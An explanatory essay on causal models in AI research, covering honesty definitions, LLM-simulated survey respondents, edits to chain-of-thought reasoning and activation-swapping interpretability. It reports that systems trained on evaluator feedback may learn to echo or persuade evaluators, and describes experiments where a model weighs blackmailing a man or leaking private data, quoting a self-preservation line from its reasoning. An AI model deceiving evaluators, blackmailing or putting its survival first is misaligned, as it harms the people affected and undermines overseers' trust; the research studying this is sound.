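In another of their examples, an AI system judges whether code is correct. An evaluator gives feedback on the answer, and the utility is 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess about the code. The utility node poses no problem because it is a defined quantity with no outgoing arrows. The feedback node is less clear because it stands for both the feedback and the person whose best guess determines it, and the evaluator's beliefs have no node of their own. Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator has a correct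 model of the world, and note that a fuller treatment would represent the evaluator's model separately.

This makes the feedback node similar to the merged node for the chatbot user's reaction. If an evaluator reads the system's answer before judging the code, the answer may change what they believe about the code. The system can then earn its reward by working out what the evaluator already believes and agreeing with it, or by persuading them of something else. The diagram admits an incentive on the feedback, but it can't distinguish persuasion from agreement. Separate nodes for the evaluator's belief before the answer, their belief after it and their verdict would distinguish the two.

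The AI system's beliefs have no node either. Friedl and colleagues represent them as a whole causal model, which may differ from the true one, and call an answer honest if it gives the most probable value according to the system's model. In one of their examples, a soccer referee wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes. His model has the same variables as the true one but lacks the arrow from the player's position to the linesmen's report, so he ignores a correct report and makes a call that is honest but false.

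Leaving out a node for honesty is the right choice, because an answer's honesty depends entirely on the answer, the system's beliefs and what it observed, so nobody could hold those fixed and make the answer honest. But the definition assumes that each question refers to exactly one variable, shared by the AI system and the people asking. "Is the wind above 20 miles an hour?" meets this condition well enough, but "Is my wellbeing improving?" may not, in which case the definition doesn't pick out a single honest answer.

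The most important distinction in Friedl and colleagues' diagrams is between the truth about the code and the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the two always agree, so an honest system gets the same reward on every example as a system that says whatever the evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't favor one capable system over another may then produce the second kind, which fails on code with a bug too subtle for the evaluator to find. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system says what the evaluator would believe.

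In the training data, the evaluator never thinks wrong code is right, so no statistical test on that data would separate the truth from the evaluator's guess. Independent manipulability requires only that such a mistake be possible, and a subtle enough bug would produce one. If a modeler merged the two variables because they never differed in the data, the diagram would not distinguish the honest system from the one that repeats the evaluator's opinion.

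## Prompts, written reasoning and internal representations as variables

Language models are easier to experiment on than users or evaluators. Researchers can edit the text a model reads, the reasoning it writes and its internal representations, then rerun it as often as they like. They can see exactly what they edited by comparing the two versions. But they usually want to know the effect of a price, a reason or a concept, and an edit meant to change only one of these may change other things too.

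### Changing a price in a prompt

Some companies use language models to simulate customers for market research. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested how well this works when a researcher varies a price. The results here come from the November 2025 version.

They tried 11 prices for each of 40 supermarket products, from zero to twice the regular price. For each product and price, they told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as a customer who sees the product in a grocery store at that price, and asked whether it would buy. They ran each prompt 50 times. They put the same questions to 991 people in a sample that matched the US population.

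People's willingness to buy fell as the price rose, but the simulated customers' willingness rose and then fell, even excluding the odd case of a price of zero.

To find out why, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in details that the prompt left out. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiration date. These details are correlated in real stores, but a customer who sees expensive cola next to other expensive cola faces a different choice from one who sees it next to cheap cola.

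Editing the price in the prompt is an ideal intervention on a few characters of text but not on the price, because the edit also affects the purchase through the competitor's price. In a real store, the competitor's price is already set when the experimenter changes a label. In the simulation, the model fills in that price and the other products' details after reading the label.

Gui and Toubia argue that the prompt is ambiguous between two questions: what a customer does when someone sets the price to $5, and what a customer does when the price happens to be $5. The answers, P(purchase | do(price)) and P(purchase | price), differ for the same reason that pushing a barometer needle differs from reading it. Since both questions lead to the same prompt but have different correct answers, no model, however good, can answer both correctly.

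### Adding details and revealing the design

Gui and Toubia tried specifying more of the scene. Giving the simulated customers an age, income, occupation and other traits improved the curve but did not fully correct it. When they also set the competitor's price in the cola example at $8.26, the simulated customers bought the cola if it cost no more than $8.26 and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers don't behave like this, because many of them don't check the other price. The simulated customers gave too much weight to a detail the question mentioned, which psychologists call focalism.

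In another test, they added personal details in twelve steps and compared the model's predictions with the choices of real people. The average error in the predicted probability of a purchase was .225 with 14 demographic facts. It fell to .097 when they added a score for how easily the person spends money, then rose to about .2 as they added more traits.

Controlling for a variable in a prompt is therefore different from controlling for it in a data analysis. A statistician adjusts for the competitor's price after the shoppers have decided, so the adjustment can't affect their decisions. Putting the price in a prompt is a second intervention, which has its own effects on the model's response.

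As a remedy, Gui and Toubia recommend revealing the experiment's design in the prompt, by explaining that the price was drawn at random from a stated range. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from .532 to .397. Training the model on some of the human answers reduced the error much more, to .134 on other kinds of product, or to .113 if both the training and the test prompts revealed the design.

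An error of .397 is still very large for a probability. Revealing the design is also an ambiguous manipulation, because the revised prompt makes other changes that could explain the improvement. It tells the model to act as an expert who predicts customers' behavior instead of as a customer. It also lets the model infer the regular price, since the range runs from zero to twice that price.

### Checking for side effects

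Gui and Toubia detected the problem by asking the model about things that the price should not affect. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general test in *The Illusion of Intervention*, using what epidemiologists call negative control outcomes. The treatment can't change these outcomes, but they would reveal a difference between the groups.

In one of their experiments, each simulated respondent starts with only an age and a sex. The respondent reads a statement that border security should be a top concern or that immigrants contribute to the economy. The respondent then says how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In separate copies of the conversation, the researchers instead ask about race, citizenship, political party and other traits. In two other experiments, the simulated user talks to an AI recommender that either praises or criticizes a book or movie.

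The researchers measure the difference between the two conditions by total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | first condition) − P(z | second condition)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers z. Suppose, for example, that 60% of respondents say they are Democrats after one statement and 40% after the other, and everyone else says Republican. The distance is then ½ × (.2 + .2) = .2. Because of random variation, the measured distance will usually be somewhat above zero even if the two groups are the same.

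Lin and colleagues found substantial differences in all three experiments, although two of the weaker models showed very little difference in the movie experiment. They suggest that better models may drift more because they are better at guessing what sort of person would be in a given conversation. Hearing praise for a book can change a simulated person's race and politics, though it wouldn't change a real person's.

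To reduce the drift, the researchers ask the simulated users further questions, pick one answer at random from the runs in both conditions, and add it to the user's description in both. They repeat this until the two groups look similar. The method worked for many models but hardly changed the drift for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, in the book and movie experiments. In the survey, adding general facts such as income and education at first increased the drift for several models, while questions about the topic itself were more useful.

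One of the statements about immigration mentions national security, and one of the control questions asks how high a priority dealing with terrorism should be. The statement could change a real person's answer to that question, so part of the measured drift may be ordinary persuasion. This objection doesn't apply to the control question about race. The experiments also don't compare the simulated users with real people, and Gui and Toubia's results suggest that a longer description could reduce drift while making the answers less realistic.

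Researchers who edit a concept in a text often check the edit itself. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), an editing model must change only one attribute or reply that this is impossible. Another model judges the result, and software checks, for example, that gender markers match the edit and that the length is 0.75 to 1.30 times the original. These checks catch careless rewriting, but they wouldn't catch the problem with prices, where the researchers changed a single number and the side effects arose in how the model read it.

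Some concepts are hard to separate even in the text of a prompt. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the example of "Person 1 is a gay man," which states both a sexual orientation and a gender, so deleting the sentence to remove one also removes the other. Politeness is even harder to isolate because it isn't tied to particular words. Someone can make a request more polite by adding "please," apologizing or explaining why they are asking, and each of these could lead a model to different guesses about who they are.

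### Editing a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to find out why a model did something. This works only if the written reasons are connected to what produced the answer, so researchers test this by editing the reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) uses causal model notation for these edits. The intervention do(s_k = s′_k) replaces step k with a step that contradicts it, and the model then regenerates all later steps.

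*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates what can happen next. A model has written that a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, which makes 8. The researchers change this to 7 more, which makes 12. The model may

- carry the error forward and say she has 12 apples,
- notice that the problem says 3 and correct the total to 8, or
- say she has 8 apples, as if the edited line weren't there.

In the last case, the line had no effect on the answer. It would be wrong to conclude that the model didn't add 5 and 3. It can do the sum in its internal activations, using the question, which nobody edited. A simple graph of the situation has two paths to the answer:

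question → written step → answer

question → internal computation → answer

Editing a written reasoning step removes the arrow into that step and leaves the other path to the answer unchanged. This clean intervention on the text shows whether the answer depended on it, but not whether the model performed the calculation that the text describes.

A test that looks only at final answers also can't distinguish a model that ignores the edit from one that corrects it. The edited line did affect the second model, causing it to write an extra sentence.

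An edit could also change a model's behavior by making it suspect tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models detect changes to their reasoning with only very modest accuracy, and detect changes to another model's reasoning about as well. This makes suspicion a smaller worry, but a model can still reject a wrong sum without suspecting that anyone inserted it.

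### Handwritten and natural sentences

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of putting an idea into a model's reasoning. They used two scenarios in which the model acts as an agent. In one, it can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. In the other, it can expose private information as a whistleblower. In each scenario, they inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

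Some of these sentences were handwritten. To get the others, the researchers had the model continue from the same point many times and picked a continuation with the intended meaning. They then checked whether the reasoning just after the insertion ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed the plan:

| Scenario | Type of sentence | No effect | Acknowledged | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
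| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Model's own | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Model's own | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

The model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as its own. In the blackmail scenario, though, the two types changed the model's plan almost equally often. They differed much more in their effect on what the model finally did. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while the model's own sentences cut these rates by up to 100% for some kinds of content.

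Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate how much the reasoning matters. The results also fit the pattern of total cholesterol, where the same value can arise in several ways that have different effects. Both methods set "the reasoning expresses doubt here" to 1, but they use different sentences to do so.

Confounding can't explain the gap, because what a model writes next depends only on the text so far, its weights and settings, and a random draw. A given sentence therefore has the same effect whether a researcher typed it or the model produced it. Each method correctly answers a different question. The model's own sentences show what tends to follow when it writes doubts about its plan without intervention, which is what someone reading its reasoning for warning signs needs to know. Handwritten sentences show what happens if a developer inserts a warning.

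Removing an idea from a model's reasoning can also mean either deleting a sentence once or keeping the idea out entirely, because the model may write something similar a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out, and counted the attempts. Removing statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," took about one to four attempts. It hardly affected what the model did, with a score of .001 to .003 on a scale where 0 means no change. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. When the researchers removed each sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important.

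### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

A variable for what the reasoning explicitly states can miss how the reasoning affects the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that led to that answer without mentioning the hint.

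They then deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and let the model finish. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The word "Wait," with which the model often starts to reconsider, appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning, which was one sign of the hint's influence.

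In this experiment, the hint affects the wording of many sentences, and the wording affects the answer. A diagram whose only node between the hint and the answer is "the reasoning mentions the hint" would miss this path, because that node is always 0. The whole text is the variable that carries the effect, although nobody could detect the hint by reading it.

### Swapping activations

To find out whether a model does a calculation internally, researchers need variables for what happens inside it. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can overwrite any of these numbers, but a single one rarely has a clear meaning, so they propose a variable and test it by swapping activations between two runs of the network.

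Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a simple task to study this method. The network receives four items and has to say whether the first pair matches if and only if the second pair does. The test goes as follows:

1. Propose an algorithm. Here, V1 = 1 if the first two items match, V2 = 1 if the last two match, and the answer is "true" if V1 = V2.
2. Choose a map that converts the activations in one layer into new quantities, and assign some of these quantities to V1 and others to V2.
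3. Run the network on two inputs. Copy the part that stands for V1 from the second run into the first, convert everything back into activations and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Suppose the first input is A, A, B, C, so V1 = 1, V2 = 0 and the answer is "false." The second input is D, E, F, F, so V1 = 0. After the swap, the algorithm has V1 = V2 = 0 and answers "true." If the network's answer also changes to "true," the pair counts as a success. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of successes over many pairs of inputs.

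The result depends on what kinds of map the researchers allow. The simplest kind assigns whole neurons to each variable. A linear map uses directions, which are weighted sums of many neurons, and a non-linear map can combine the neurons in any reversible way. Researchers usually don't know the right map, so they train one to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

### With an unrestricted map, almost any algorithm fits

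Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The theorem assumes that:

1. the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can,
2. no layer loses information about the input,
3. every layer has activations that would lead to each possible answer,
4. the steps of the algorithm can be assigned to the network's layers in the right order, and
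5. the network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, and for any answer, some setting of them makes the network give it. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore act as a lookup table. For each swap, it looks up the answer the algorithm calls for and sets the activations to produce that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

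The theorem only establishes that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to train one. They used Pythia, a family of small research language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to," which should continue with "Juana." The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in untrained models with random weights. On the matching task, the best maps exceeded 80% in a small untrained network.

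These untrained models can't do the tasks, so they can't be using the algorithms. However, one algorithm for the matching task, which stores a copy of the first item, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the non-linear map was too small for it.

The variables that these maps define can pass the tests for good variables from earlier sections. Because the map is reversible and assigns separate quantities to V1 and V2, every combination of their values corresponds to some state of the activations, so the variables pass the test of independent manipulability. When all the swaps succeed, different realizations of V1 = 1 lead to the same answer, so setting V1 also has an unambiguous effect on the answer. But gerrymandered variables such as C and D at least described the particles correctly, whereas a non-linear map can describe an untrained network as running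 an algorithm that it doesn't run.

### Limits on the map

Researchers therefore need to restrict the maps somehow, which amounts to restricting the variables. One option is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. Their ordinary tests also used new sentences, but with familiar names, and the maps for untrained models passed them. So the new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way a lookup table can't handle.

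Another option is to allow only linear maps, on the theory that networks represent concepts as directions. This gave more sensible results. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, while a complicated non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they can also learn the task. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results intuitively convincing but could not justify that intuition formally. They advise researchers to use linear maps when there is reason to think the concept is represented linearly, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

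Researchers disagree about whether neural networks represent concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found some in smaller networks. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence of non-linear representations in neural networks generally.

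*Parasite Features* also shows that linear maps are not safe. Its example is a model that uses one direction to represent whether a word is singular or plural, and that also has an inert neuron with no effect on anything. A map can use a direction halfway between the two. To see why this matters, let n be the model's real number direction and m the inert neuron, and suppose a researcher swaps their sum, n + m, while keeping their difference, n − m, fixed. This is the same mixing as with the two particles:

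| | n | m | n + m | n − m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second run | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| First run after the swap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The real direction n was 0 in both runs, but the swap sets it to 1. If the inert neuron carries information about number, the swap transfers that information into the direction the model uses, and the experiment seems to show that the model was using n + m.

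A swap can also put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many methods and that some experiments multiply a feature's strength by up to 15. Such a state may be harmless, or it may trigger behavior unrelated to how the network normally works. Overwriting activations, like inserting a handwritten sentence, can be an exact intervention and still provide little evidence about the values that occur naturally.

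### What counts as an intervention on a learned variable

Training a map until the swaps succeed raises a more general problem, which *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) introduces with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until A keeps its distribution, and Sofia says this confirms her model.

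Her prediction can't fail, because she counts an action as an intervention on B alone only if the result matches it. Someone who believed that B causes A could defend that model the same way.

To make this precise, Jørgensen and colleagues separate the actions people can take in the world from the interventions in a model, and call a rule that connects the two an interpretation. They prove that Sofia's rule is hard to avoid. Four requirements for an interpretation seem reasonable:

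1. If the result of an action matches what the model predicts for some intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
2. An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
3. Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeler is considering.
4. An action that creates new statistical dependencies, beyond those the graph allows, doesn't count as an intervention.

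Any interpretation that meets all four agrees with Sofia's on every action that changes the data. Under her rule, every model that fits passively observed data also passes every experiment.

Modelers therefore have to drop one of the requirements. If they drop the first, they can require an intervention to cut a variable off completely from its usual causes. If they drop the second, an action that changes several variables can count as an intervention on just one of them, and the model fails if its prediction for that one is wrong. Under either rule, an action that raises only LDL can refute the model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease, even if the researcher has never heard of LDL. But when people can act in many ways, some action will probably refute even a sensible model.

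Jørgensen and colleagues also consider counting only the simplest way of setting a variable. In their example, a person can walk to one of six positions. The three on the left have rewards of +1, −1 and +1, and the three on the right have −1, +1 and −1. A model with only "side" and "reward" predicts that going left gives +1 with probability 2/3. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose one of the three positions at random. It is wrong if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, because the person then always goes to the nearest position on the left, which has a reward of −1. The modeler needs a reason from outside the model for deciding which way is simplest.

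In established sciences, researchers can usually rely on shared practice to determine what counts as a proper experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that this works for AI. Developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it on human ratings or on written principles, and researchers have no agreed basis for saying whether these two methods set the same variable. Shared practice will be even less reliable if an AI system proposes the experiments and judges the results while a human carries them out.

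Activation swapping has an advantage here because there is no dispute about what it means to overwrite a number in a computer, only about whether overwriting certain numbers sets V1. A researcher who trains a map until the network's answers agree with the algorithm is in Sofia's position, since the agreement decides which changes count as setting V1. If the researcher instead fixes the map first and then tests it on new names, the algorithm can fail the test.

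Jørgensen and colleagues define a causal representation relative to an interpretation and a set of interventions. Several different representations of one system can satisfy their definition, including useless ones. For example, a variable that is always 0 qualifies, because a model of it never makes a false prediction. They conclude that researchers need further criteria for choosing among valid representations, and they think the question of which criteria to use has been neglected.

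Researchers can decide before an experiment what an intervention on a learned variable must leave unchanged. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) discusses a method that shifts a model's activations from those typical of men's biographies toward those typical of women's. Earlier work found that this can also change the professions of the people in the biographies. If the researchers specified beforehand that professions must stay the same, the change shows that the shift was not an intervention on gender alone. If they didn't, they can describe the same result as part of the model's representation of gender, and no outcome would show that they chose the wrong variable.
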